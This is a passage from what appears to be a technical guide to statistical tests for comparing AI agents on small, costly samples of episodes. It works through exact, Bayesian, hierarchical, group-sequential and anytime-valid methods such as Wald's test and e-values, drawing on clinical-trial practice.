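Suppose agent A succeeds in 5 of 10 episodes and B in 9 of 10, at a total cost of $2,000. Their Wilson intervals, 0.24 to 0.76 and 0.60 to 0.98, overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for language model scores, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. This rule is safe but wasteful, because in large samples with equal standard errors, two equally good agents would have separate 95% intervals in only about 0.6% of evaluations, far below the permitted 5%.

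Fisher's exact test treats the total number of successes, 14, as fixed. If the agents are equally good, all 38,760 ways of placing 14 successes among 20 episodes are equally likely. B has 9 successes in 2,520 of them and 10 in 210, so the chance of a result at least this favourable to B is 2,730 / 38,760 ≈ 0.070. Including equally extreme results in A's favour doubles this to a p-value of 0.14, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is above 0.05, so the evaluator can't declare a difference.

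Fixing the total number of successes makes the test conservative, because few results are then possible. With 14 successes, the next more extreme result is 10 against 4, which has a p-value of 0.011. No result has a p-value between 0.011 and 0.14, so the 5% threshold is in effect 1.1%. Averaged over all possible totals, the false positive rate with ten episodes per agent never exceeds about 1.3%.

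Barnard's test lets the total number of successes vary. It ranks all 121 possible pairs of counts by the size of z, the difference divided by its standard error. For every success rate that the agents might share, it calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as 9 against 5. The largest of these probabilities is the p-value, which here is 0.062, at a shared rate of about 32% or 68%. Boschloo's test does the same but ranks the results by their Fisher p-values, and it never gives a larger p-value than Fisher's test. In this example, the same results are at least as extreme as 9 against 5 under both rankings, so Boschloo's p-value is also 0.062.

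Because Barnard's test considers more possible results, its false positive rate can get closer to the permitted 5%, and it usually has more power. With ten episodes per agent, its false positive rate reaches about 4.2%. If the true rates were 50% and 90%, it would detect the difference 47% of the time, compared with 30% for Fisher's test. At the true rates assumed for A and B, 50% and 70%, those figures fall to 13% and 5%, so $2,000 is not enough to detect the difference reliably with any choice of test.

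Barnard's or Boschloo's test matches the design better than Fisher's, because evaluators choose the number of episodes but not the number of successes, which would vary if they repeated the evaluation. Some statisticians still defend Fisher's approach on the ground that the total number of successes carries almost no information about which agent is better. Evaluators should choose one test in advance, since running all three and reporting the smallest p-value would break the guarantee on the false positive rate.

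Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison instead. If A succeeds in 5 of 10 episodes and B in 9 of 10, independent uniform priors give a 97% probability that B has the higher true success rate, although the 95% credible interval for the difference just includes zero. They also cite a 1969 result that shows how conservative Fisher's test is. The test's one-sided p-value of 0.070 equals the posterior probability that A is better if the evaluator starts by assuming that A always succeeds and B always fails, compared with 3% under uniform priors.

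But uniform priors are not neutral either, because they imply that two agents' success rates differ by 33 percentage points on average before any data arrive. If B is a small update to A, the evaluator should expect a much smaller difference, and a prior that reflects this would bring the 97% closer to 50%.

### Tests for paired episodes

If both agents attempt the same ten tasks, with one episode each, the exact McNemar test compares their results task by task. It counts only the tasks on which one agent succeeds and the other fails, because the rest give no evidence about which agent is better. Under the null hypothesis, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either agent.

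The same totals of 5 and 9 can then give different p-values. If B succeeded on every task that A did and on four more, all four disagreements favour B, and the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If B alone succeeded on five tasks and A alone on one, the p-value is 0.22. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, and if there are exactly six, all must favour the same agent.

A common modification, the mid-p version, counts only half the probability of the observed result, which reduces the p-value of 0.125 to 0.0625. In Arawjo's synthetic data, switching from the exact test to the mid-p version raised the overall false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.9% and average power from 28% to 33%. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, although it doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. Its rate reached 7.7% in the worst setting. Some of that excess is probably noise, since each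 setting had only 300 simulated evaluations and the exact test, whose true rate cannot exceed 5%, reached 5.3%.

For the size of the difference, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. It adds one to each agent's count of tasks that it alone solved, and adds two to the number of tasks. Dividing the adjusted counts by the adjusted number of tasks gives two proportions, b for B alone and a for A alone. The interval is

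(b − a) ± 1.96 × √{[b + a − (b − a)²] / (n + 2)}

If there are four disagreements and all favour B, b is 5/12, a is 1/12, and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.69. The paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues did nearly as well in these simulations. Its worst coverage was 89%, compared with 92% for Bonett–Price, but it had slightly more power.

### Pooling information across tasks

An exact test is exact only if its assumptions hold, including that episodes are independent. Suppose B's ten episodes came from two tasks with five episodes each, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.67. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.67 ≈ 3.7, so the ten episodes provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Using 2.7 as the sample size in the Wilson formula gives a rough interval of 0.34 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.98 if all ten episodes were independent.

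A hierarchical Bayesian model deals with this by estimating the tasks together. In the version used by Bowyer and colleagues, each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and a concentration d. A large d means that the tasks are similar, and ρ equals 1 / (1 + d). The model estimates θ and d from all the data. For given values of θ and d, its estimate for a task with s successes in m episodes is

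(dθ + s) / (d + m)

Suppose θ is 0.5 and an agent succeeds in both of its episodes on one task. If d is 10 (ρ = 0.09), the estimate for that task is 7/12, or 58%. If d is 0.5 (ρ = 0.67), the estimate is 90%. The model thus pulls a task's estimate strongly toward the average only when the tasks appear alike.

In simulations with repeated questions from the same group, only this method produced intervals for the overall mean with the right coverage at every size. The simulated data came from the method's own model, which favored it, but coverage stayed close to the target when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of overall success rates.

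*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, extends this approach to tasks within subdomains and domains. A low score on one reasoning benchmark then also lowers the estimate for another. The paper recommends the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) used a similar idea earlier in machine learning, reducing estimation error by analyzing two classifiers jointly across many data sets.

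There is some evidence of this gain on agents. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with a bootstrap that redraws whole groups of related results. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. However, stable estimates can be inaccurate, because a strong prior keeps them stable even when the prior is wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, found that well-specified models of this general type estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. These models also require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

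The main assumption is that the tasks are comparable draws from one population. If an agent is good at most office work but fails at refunds, pooling pulls the refund estimate up toward the average, which could hide the failure that matters most. Evaluators can reduce this risk by modelling known task families separately. With only two or three tasks, the data provide very little information about how much tasks differ, so the width of the interval depends largely on the prior on d.

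### Priors and borrowing from earlier agents

With only 10 episodes, the prior can easily outweigh the data. If an agent succeeds in s of n episodes and the success rate has a beta prior with parameters a and b, the posterior mean is (a + s) / (a + b + n), so the prior has the same weight as a + b extra episodes. After 9 successes in 10 episodes, a uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives an estimate of 83%. An evaluator who expects a rate near 50% might choose a = b = 10, which gives an estimate of 63% and a 95% credible interval from 46% to 79%, which excludes the observed 90%.

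Bowyer and colleagues use broad priors for this reason. They accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but say that the information needed to choose one is usually unavailable or unreliable. Arawjo's reasons for keeping evalstats mostly non-Bayesian include the difficulty of choosing priors, heavier computation, and readers' expectations.

In clinical trials, relevant earlier data often exist. When patients are scarce, investigators may add the control groups of previous trials to their own, so that more of the new patients can receive the experimental treatment. They usually give the old patients less weight than the new ones. A power prior uses a fixed weight, so at 10%, 100 earlier patients count as 10. A hierarchical model can instead reduce the weight when the old and new results disagree.

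*Don't Pass@k* likewise allows evaluators to reuse earlier evidence about a model "when justified". Suppose the version before B succeeded in 60 of 100 episodes. The table shows the effect of adding these episodes to a uniform prior for B at different weights. The last two columns give the average estimate over many evaluations of ten episodes each.

| Weight on earlier episodes | 95% interval after 9 in 10 | Average estimate if B's true rate is 60% | If it is 90% |
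|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 to 0.98 | 58% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.53 to 0.89 | 59% | 73% |
| 100% | 0.53 to 0.71 | 60% | 63% |

Borrowing data from B's predecessor helps if B is no better, but otherwise hides most of the improvement the evaluation was meant to detect. The analogy with clinical trials is also weak, because old and new control groups received the same treatment, whereas the previous version of an agent is a different agent.

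If the reference agent A has not changed, an evaluator can reuse its stored episodes and spend new money only on B, much as a clinical trial can reuse control patients from earlier trials. This could halve the cost of a comparison. Old trials can mislead because patients and general care change over time, and stored episodes can mislead if the tasks, scaffold, token limit or scoring have changed since. Some fresh episodes of A can serve as a check, but ten would usually miss a shift of 20 percentage points in its success rate. Keeping the old software environment and rescoring the stored episodes with the current scorer gives better protection. Reporting the result with and without the stored episodes shows how much the conclusion depends on them.

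## Group-sequential tests with a few planned looks

A group-sequential test sets stricter thresholds for a few planned looks, so the overall false positive rate stays at α. According to *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026), it is the most widely used adaptive design in confirmatory clinical trials.

### How the test works

The evaluator first sets a maximum number of episodes and decides when to look. In the comparison of agents A and B, suppose the looks come after 31, 62 and 93 episodes per agent. At each look, the evaluator calculates z from all the episodes so far. If z is beyond the threshold for that look, in either direction, the evaluator stops and declares a difference. Otherwise the evaluator runs the next batch. If z is still short of the threshold at the last look, the evaluation ends without a declared difference.

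Suppose the thresholds are 3.471, 2.454 and 2.004. After 31 episodes each, A has 16 successes and B has 22. This gives a z of 1.56, which is below 3.471, so the evaluation continues. After 62 episodes each, A has 31 successes and B has 45, a difference of 0.226. The overall success rate is 76/124 = 0.613, so the standard error under the null hypothesis is √(2 × 0.613 × 0.387 / 62) ≈ 0.0875, and z is about 2.58. This is above 2.454, so the evaluation stops. It has cost $12,400, and skipping the last 62 episodes saves $6,200.

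### Where the thresholds come from

Under the null hypothesis, each z roughly follows a standard normal distribution. The values at different looks are correlated, because later looks include the earlier data. If the first look has n₁ episodes per agent and a later one has n₂, then

z₂ = √(n₁/n₂) × z₁ + √(1 − n₁/n₂) × z_new

where z_new comes only from the episodes added since the first look and is independent of z₁. The correlation between z₁ and z₂ is therefore √(n₁/n₂). With three equally spaced looks, it is 0.71 between the first two, 0.82 between the last two, and 0.58 between the first and the last.

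Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, gives a general form that replaces the number of episodes with the information, I, which is 1 divided by the variance of the estimated difference. If the true difference is θ, the z-values at all the looks are jointly normal. At look k, z has mean θ√I_k and variance 1, and the correlation between two looks is the square root of the ratio of the earlier look's information to the later look's. This holds approximately for many kinds of outcome, so the same thresholds work for success rates, average scores and completion times.

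Once the joint distribution is known, a computer can calculate the chance that z crosses at least one of a given set of thresholds. For three looks with a threshold of 1.96 each time, the chance is 10.7%. Raising all three thresholds to 2.289 lowers it to 5%. Many other sets of thresholds also give 5%, and some make it easier to stop early than others.

### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds

Pocock's design uses the constant threshold of 2.289. The O'Brien–Fleming design, used in the example above, starts with a high threshold of 3.471 and divides it by the square root of the look number, which gives 3.471/√2 = 2.454 at the second look and 3.471/√3 = 2.004 at the third.

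If the overall success rate is about 50%, the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds require one agent to lead by 14 successes at each look, after 31, 62 and 93 episodes per agent. Between equally good agents, a lead of 14 would be very surprising after 31 episodes but only moderately surprising after 93. Pocock's design needs a larger maximum sample for the same power, so its looks would come after 36, 72 and 108 episodes per agent, with required leads of 10, 14 and 17.

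The table compares the two designs for three equally spaced looks, a two-sided α of 0.05 and 80% power. Sample sizes are relative to that of a fixed-sample test with the same power.

| | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for z | 2.289, 2.289, 2.289 | 3.471, 2.454, 2.004 |
| False positive rate added at each look | 2.2%, 1.6%, 1.2% | 0.05%, 1.4%, 3.6% |
| Maximum size | 1.17 | 1.02 |
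| Average size if there is no difference | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Average size if the difference is as planned | 0.82 | 0.86 |

If B really is 20 points better than A, the average saving is modest under either design. Pocock's advantage grows when the difference is larger than planned. If B's true success rate were 90%, Pocock's design would stop at the first look about 94% of the time and cost roughly $7,600 on average, compared with about 48% and roughly $9,400 for O'Brien–Fleming.

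Under Pocock's design, a z of 2.1 at the last look falls short of the 2.289 threshold, even though it would be significant in a fixed-sample test. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, reports that many clinicians find this result hard to accept, and it recommends thresholds that start strict and end close to the usual one. O'Brien–Fleming-type rules follow this pattern, and about 61% of published group-sequential trials use them. An evaluator who expects either a very large difference or none might still prefer Pocock's design. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the Wang–Tsiatis family, which includes the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming designs and others between them.

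More looks reduce the average sample size further, but with diminishing returns. Jennison calculated the best possible designs for a one-sided test with 90% power that can also stop early when there seems to be no effect. The table shows their average sample size as a percentage of the fixed sample, averaged over the cases of no effect and the planned effect.

| Looks | Maximum 5% above fixed sample | Best possible maximum |
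|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 73% (maximum 13% above) |
| 3 | 69% | 65% (23% above) |
| 5 | 65% | 59% (38% above) |
| 10 | 62% | 54% (60% above) |
| 20 | 61% | 52% (80% above) |

Three to five looks achieve most of the possible saving. This is convenient when episodes are long, because each extra look may mean waiting for another batch to finish.

### Alpha spending when the looks move

The thresholds so far assume equally spaced looks. In practice, a server may fail, or a provider may limit requests, and the first look may come after 40 episodes per agent instead of 31. In 1983, Lan and DeMets proposed a solution called alpha spending. The evaluator chooses in advance a function f(t) that says how much of α the test may have used by the time a fraction t of the maximum information is available. A function that imitates O'Brien–Fleming is

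f(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96 / √t)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. One that imitates Pocock is f(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t). Both reach 5% at t = 1.

Suppose the looks actually come after 40, 70 and 93 episodes per agent. At the first look, t = 40/93 = 0.43. The O'Brien–Fleming function allows a cumulative false positive rate of 0.28% at this point, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.99. The Pocock function would allow 2.8%. At the second look, t is 0.75 and the O'Brien–Fleming function allows 2.39% in total, so the second threshold must produce a first false alarm in a further 2.11% of evaluations. Calculated from the joint distribution, that threshold is about 2.28. The last look uses the remaining 2.61%.

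Each threshold depends only on the looks up to that point, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the number or timing of later looks in advance. But the timing must not depend on which agent is ahead. Adding a look because B has just had a run of successes would raise the false positive rate, even with a spending function.

Online experiments use the same method. Spotify's *sequential testing* describes a platform with one look per planned day of an experiment and O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds, which it says typically increase the required sample by only 1 to 5%.

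### Stopping for futility

Both designs above stop early only when the results show a significant difference, so they save little when the agents are equally good. A futility stop ends an evaluation that is unlikely to reach that result. A common criterion is conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the results so far and an assumed true difference.

Suppose that after 62 episodes per agent, A has 33 successes and B has 36, so z is 0.54. Two thirds of the planned episodes are complete, and the final z will be 0.816 × 0.54 + 0.577 × z_new. To exceed the last threshold of 2.004, z_new must be above 2.70. If B is truly 20 points better, z_new has a mean of 1.64, and the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 14%. If the true difference is only the observed 5 points, the chance is about 1%. Because the assumed difference changes the result so much, the evaluator should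 choose it in advance. A Bayesian alternative, the predictive probability of success, averages conditional power over all plausible differences. With a flat prior, it is about 3% here. Stopping at this point saves $6,200.

Futility stops are especially useful when many new agents are no better than the old one. *Introduction to rpact* (Wassmer and Pahlke, 2023), a course on trial-design software, gives an example with looks at 30%, 60% and 100% of the maximum sample size. The trial tests only whether the new treatment is better, with a one-sided α of 0.025 and 80% power, and stops for futility if the new treatment is behind at either interim look. The maximum sample size is 7% larger than in a fixed-sample design, but the average is 88% of the fixed size if the planned effect exists and 64% if there is no effect. For agents A and B, the maximum is 97 episodes per agent, and the average is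 about 58 if they are equally good, compared with more than 92 for the O'Brien–Fleming design without futility stops.

A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. A binding rule requires the evaluator to stop. Some of the stopped evaluations would have produced false positives later, so the thresholds for declaring a difference are set lower. If the evaluator continues anyway, those false positives return and the overall rate can exceed α. With a non-binding rule, the thresholds are calculated as if there were no futility stops, so the evaluator is free to ignore the rule. The example from Wassmer and Pahlke is non-binding. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline published by the US drug regulator, generally recommends non-binding rules because a decision to stop often has to consider other evidence, such as safety. An evaluator of agents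 might likewise want to continue past a futility stop to learn whether B, though no more successful than A, causes less damage.

### Changing the sample size midway

An evaluator may also find partway through that the planned sample size is wrong. Changing it is safest when the mistake was a poor guess about something other than the difference between the agents, such as the intraclass correlation ρ. With six episodes per task and ρ = 0.67, the comparison of A and B needed 66 tasks per agent. If ρ appears closer to 0.4 in early results, the design effect falls from about 4.3 to 3, and 46 tasks per agent are enough, which saves 240 episodes, or $24,000. The evaluator can estimate ρ for each agent without comparing their success rates, so the change reveals little about which agent is ahead. The FDA likewise asks sponsors to make such changes without knowing which patients received which treatment.

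It is riskier to enlarge the sample because the observed difference is disappointing. According to FDA, this can more than double the false positive rate if the analysis ignores the change. A combination test avoids the problem. The evaluator calculates a separate z from the episodes before the change and from those after it, and combines them as

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, with w₁² + w₂² = 1

If the original plan was 31 episodes per agent followed by 62 more, the weights are √(1/3) and √(2/3), and they stay the same even if the second stage grows to 120. Under the null hypothesis, z₂ has a standard normal distribution whatever second-stage size the evaluator chose, so the combined z does too. The drawback is that each episode in an enlarged second stage counts for less than each episode in the first.

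Jennison doubts that enlarging a sample in this way is usually worthwhile. His main example is a published plan for a schizophrenia trial with 442 patients and 61% power. The investigators would examine the first 208 outcomes and add up to 442 more patients if conditional power fell in a "promising zone" between 36.5% and 80%. This raised the power only to 66%, which a fixed trial of 490 patients would have matched. A group-sequential design with a maximum of 514 patients and a single interim look had the same power with a smaller average size, whatever the true effect. Jennison therefore recommends planning a sufficiently large maximum and stopping early when possible. The "start small and ask for more" approach also requires committing to a large maximum, because the money for the extra patients must be available if the rule adds them.

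### Simon's two-stage design for one agent

Sometimes the question is whether a single agent is good enough to be worth further testing. Richard Simon's two-stage design, published in 1989 for early cancer trials, answers this with exact binomial probabilities. Suppose a success rate of 50% would be too low and 70% would be good. The design with the smallest average size when the true rate is 50%, for a one-sided α of 0.05 and 80% power, is as follows:

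- Run 15 episodes. If 8 or fewer succeed, stop and drop the agent.
- Otherwise, run 28 more. If at least 27 of the 43 succeed, conclude that the true rate is above 50%.

An agent with a true rate of 50% has a 69.6% chance of failing the first stage, so the test uses an average of 15 + 28 × 0.304 ≈ 23.5 episodes, which cost $2,350. To find the false positive rate, the evaluator takes each possible first-stage count from 9 to 15, multiplies its probability by the chance that the second stage brings the total to at least 27, and adds the results to get 4.99%. The same calculation at a true rate of 70% gives a power of 80.4%. A one-stage exact test with similar error rates always needs 37 episodes.

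The first-stage rule is binding because always running all 43 episodes would raise the false positive rate to 6.3%. An agent whose true success rate is 70% has a 13% chance of being dropped after the first 15 episodes. These figures assume a new task for every episode. Software in the R Project archive can find such designs for other success rates.

### Unfinished and late episodes

Stopping early saves money only on episodes that have not yet run. Patients usually join a trial slowly, but an evaluator can launch every episode at once, leaving nothing to save when the first results arrive. The FDA warns that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when patients enrol quickly relative to the time it takes to observe their outcomes. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running episodes in successive batches, but the evaluation then takes longer. If episodes can last 24 hours, three batches take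 up to three days, compared with one day for a single large batch.

As a compromise, the evaluator can start part of the next batch while waiting. If ten further episodes per agent are running when z crosses the threshold at the second look, the evaluator saves 42 episodes instead of 62. Unlike patients in a trial, unfinished episodes can be shut down, which saves the rest of their cost. If they do finish, the evaluator should report the result both with and without them, as the FDA recommends for trials. For example, if B's lead shrinks from 14 to 12 successes after those ten extra episodes per agent, z falls to about 2.0. The test at the look is still valid, but the evaluator should report the drop. In 2013, Hampson and Jennison developed designs that include such late outcomes in the final decision.

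A more serious problem arises if an early look includes only the episodes that have finished. Suppose half the tasks are short and half are long. Both agents succeed on 80% of the short tasks, but A succeeds on 20% of the long ones and B on 60%. The overall rates are still 50% and 70%. After five hours, perhaps only the short tasks are complete, and the agents look equally good. Stopping for futility then would miss B's 40-point advantage on the long tasks. Early results can also exaggerate a difference. If one agent gives up quickly when stuck and the other keeps trying until its token limit, the early results will contain most of the first agent's failures but few of the second's.

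The remedy is to define each look by episodes launched rather than episodes finished. The first look covers the first 31 episodes launched for each agent, and the evaluator waits until all of them have a score or have reached the time limit, which counts as a failure. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, an online guide to adaptive trials, describes a similar rule in a trial whose interim look was to include the first 150 randomized subjects who had completed all their evaluations through day 60. Each batch should also contain the same mix of short and long tasks.

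Knowing the interim results can also change how people run an evaluation. For clinical trials, the FDA recommends that an independent committee, and not the sponsor, see these results. In an agent evaluation, the staff who repair tasks and review suspicious episodes might treat the agents differently if they know which one is ahead. A script that calculates z and reports only "continue" or "stop" removes most of this risk.

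### Small batches and repeated tasks

The thresholds rely on a normal approximation, which is least reliable in the tails, where the first O'Brien–Fleming threshold lies. In the comparison of A and B, the approximation works well if both true success rates are 50%. The exact chance of a false alarm after 31 episodes per agent is then 0.050%, compared with 0.052% in theory, and the overall false positive rate for the three looks is about 5.3%. If both rates are 90%, however, the chance of a false alarm at the first look drops to about 0.001%, so that look is nearly useless. For skewed outcomes such as cost or damage, the approximation can err in either direction, and a few extreme episodes can dominate z. With small batches, the evaluator should simulate the whole procedure at several plausible success rates, or calculate thresholds from binomial probabilities as Simon's design does.

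Repeated tasks also change the schedule. Suppose an evaluator has only 20 tasks and runs one more episode on each before every look. If ρ is 0.67, the evaluator has 78% of the final information at the first look and 93% at the second, instead of 33% and 67%. Thresholds for equally spaced looks would be needlessly strict at the start, and the last two batches would add little. The solution is to use alpha spending with the actual information fractions, and standard errors that allow for repeated tasks. *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (2026) develops a method for this kind of grouped and incomplete data, with both Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds.

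### Recent designs and their use on AI systems

The traditional thresholds control the false positive rate but don't minimize the average sample size. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ham, Jasin and Zhao, 2026) gives a method for finding thresholds that do both. The method simulates a few thousand evaluations with and without the planned effect. It then solves an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, to find the thresholds with the smallest average sample size that satisfy the limits on error. The 0-or-1 variables record whether each simulated evaluation crosses a threshold. One such calculation took about 30 minutes.

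In simulations with three looks and a maximum of 100 observations, the optimized design stopped after 38 observations on average, compared with 40 for a Pocock-type rule and 50 for an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule. The optimized design used 4.5 of the permitted 5 percentage points of α at the first look. Ham and colleagues therefore suggest that spending α early is better when the aim is to reject the null hypothesis quickly.

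The simulated effect was very large, however. A fixed sample of about 25 would have given 80% power, so the first look, after about 33 observations, already had more data than necessary. The comparison also set no meaningful power requirement. For agents A and B, the first look has 31 episodes per agent, and even a test that spent all of α there would detect the 20-point difference only 38% of the time. Spending α early would leave little for the later looks, which provide most of the power. The method does allow a power requirement, and an evaluator with a tight budget should include one.

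Ham and colleagues also tested their design on data from a trial of kidney injury alerts, in which 27% of treated patients and 31% of controls had a bad outcome. Over 2,000 random orderings of the patients, their design stopped on average after 2,491 of the about 3,200 patients, and O'Brien–Fleming after 2,666. This 7% reduction is probably a better guide to ordinary use. They note that an earlier method already finds exact optimal designs for success-or-failure outcomes. That method would suit many agent evaluations.

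Group-sequential tests have also shortened A/B tests, which randomly show users different versions of a product. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) applied one to about 2,000 experiments at Meta that normally ran for 14 days. The test checked the results daily from day 5 and stopped an experiment when the predictive probability of success was high or low enough. The average duration fell by 43%, to 8.0 days, with a target false positive rate of 10%. Most of the reduction came from allowing early stopping rather than from the specific rule, since in simulations the average fell to 9.0 days with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds and to 8.2 days with the paper's new rule.

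Two practical problems at Meta also arise with agents. The same users appear on consecutive days, much like repeated episodes on the same tasks, so each extra day adds less information than a day of new users would. Perini and colleagues measured this correlation in past experiments that compared identical versions, and adjusted the thresholds for it. The design also keeps the ordinary threshold on the last day, which is possible only because its futility stops are binding. If staff let an experiment continue after a futility stop, the chance of a false positive rises, so Perini and colleagues propose automating the stops.

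No published evaluation of a language-model agent appears to have used a classical group-sequential design. *AgentAssay* (2026), which tests agents for regressions, uses a sequential test that can stop after any episode. The closest examples come from question answering and an older kind of agent.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's design to stored results from models that answer questions about images. It compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50 on a leaderboard. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the test usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the full set. The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, whereas a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. This comparison favours the sequential test because it could use up to 14,400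 questions. Its batches of 100 questions also make the normal approximation much safer than it would be for long agent tasks.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the case of costly episodes. It compares reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, on simulated robots. Each score required training an agent from scratch, and most of the 18 comparable papers they surveyed had used five scores or fewer. They check the results after every five scores per agent, up to a maximum of 30 in their example. If two agents are equivalent, the labels on their scores are interchangeable, so the test sets its threshold by shuffling the labels many times and calculating the resulting differences between the agents, rather than by using a normal approximation. On one simulated robot, five scores each were enough to separate the agents SAC and PPO. On another,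 the test found no difference between them even after 30. With so few scores, the test's guarantee applies to the claim that the two sets of scores come from different distributions. It applies to the claim that one agent has a higher mean only in large samples.

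## Tests that allow a look after every episode

A group-sequential test can stop only at its planned looks, and in the comparison of agents A and B the first look comes after 31 episodes per agent. At $100 an episode, an evaluator may prefer to check after every one. Several tests allow this while keeping the false positive rate at or below α. Some require a maximum number of episodes, fixed in advance. Others are anytime-valid, meaning their error guarantee holds however often the evaluator looks and whenever the evaluation stops.

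### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the oldest of these tests in the 1940s. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a single agent succeeds 50% or 70% of the time, with a one-sided α of 0.05 and 80% power. After each episode, the evaluator divides the probability of the outcome at a success rate of 70% by its probability at 50%, and multiplies a running ratio by the result. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and a failure by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Testing stops at either of two thresholds:

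- If the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, conclude that the rate is 70%.
- If the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21, drop the agent.

Any series of outcomes that ends at the upper threshold is at least 16 times as likely when the rate is 70% as when it is 50%. So if such series have a total probability of 80% at a rate of 70%, their total probability at a rate of 50% is at most 80%/16 = 5%.

The logarithm of the ratio can be used to estimate the average number of episodes. At a true rate of 70%, each episode adds an average of 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082 to the logarithm. Its final value is about ln 16 = 2.77 in 80% of evaluations and ln 0.21 = −1.56 in the rest, which averages to 1.91. Dividing 1.91 by 0.082 gives about 23 episodes. The same calculation at a true rate of 50% gives about 15. The real averages are slightly higher because the ratio usually jumps a little past the threshold.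 A fixed test needs 37 episodes, so the average cost falls from $3,700 to roughly $2,300 for a good agent and $1,500 for a poor one.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer episodes on average at either of the two hypothesized rates. The proof does not cover the rates in between. At 60%, the ratio has almost no tendency to rise or fall, and roughly a quarter of evaluations would run past 37 episodes. The test has no maximum length, and adding one changes its error rates.

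*AgentAssay* uses Wald's test to find regressions, cases where a change to an agent's prompt, tools or model has made it worse. The verdict can be pass, fail or, if there are too few episodes to tell, inconclusive. In experiments with five models and three scenarios, the test reduced the number of episodes by 78%, more than the roughly 50% that the paper gives as a general expectation or the 38% to 59% in the example above. The agents were probably further from the dividing line than the test assumed, which makes any sequential test stop sooner. The episodes were also very cheap, at about 3 cents each ($227 for all 7,605). The paper also compares records of how agents behaved. This method detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none, although a change in behavior does not necessarily mean that an agent has become worse.

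### E-values as a bet

The same multiplication works as a bet against the null hypothesis that the agent's success rate is at most 50%. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. Each success multiplies it by 1.4 and each failure by 0.6. If the true rate is p, the expected multiplier is 1.4p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.8p. This equals 1 at p = 50% and is less than 1 for smaller p, so under the null hypothesis the bet is fair or unfavourable. The stake at any point is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the stake reaches 1/α = 20. Nine successes in a row are enough, since 1.4⁹ ≈ 20.7.

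The proof that this is valid takes only a few steps. Suppose the evaluator stops when the stake first reaches 20, or after N episodes if it never does. No stopping rule can turn a fair game into a favourable one, so the expected final stake is still at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Let q be the probability that the stake reaches 20. The final stake is then at least 20 with probability q and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least 20q. Therefore 20q ≤ 1, and q ≤ 5%. This holds for every N, so it also holds without any limit:

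P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, holds for every stopping rule, including rules that the evaluator invents partway through the evaluation.

The table compares this bet with other tests of a single agent at a one-sided α of 0.05. The figures for Wald's test and for the bet without a limit are approximate.

| Test | Maximum episodes | Power at 70% | Average episodes at 70% | Average episodes at 50% |
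|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exact test | 37 | 80% | 37 | 37 |
| Simon's two-stage design | 43 | 80% | 39 | 23.5 |
| Wald's test | none | 80% | 23 | 15 |
| Bet, at most 37 episodes | 37 | 64% | 27 | 37 |
| Bet, no limit | none | 100% | 36 | usually never stops |

With a limit of 37 episodes, the bet has less power than the fixed test because its actual false positive rate is only 2.8%. The rest of the permitted 5% allows for false positives that could occur only after episode 37. Raising the limit to about 52 episodes would bring the power to 80%. Wald's test is shorter mainly because it stops early when an agent is poor. An evaluator using the bet can also stop at any time, since stopping without rejecting the null hypothesis cannot add false positives. Wald's upper threshold can be as low as 16 only if the evaluator always stops at the lower one.

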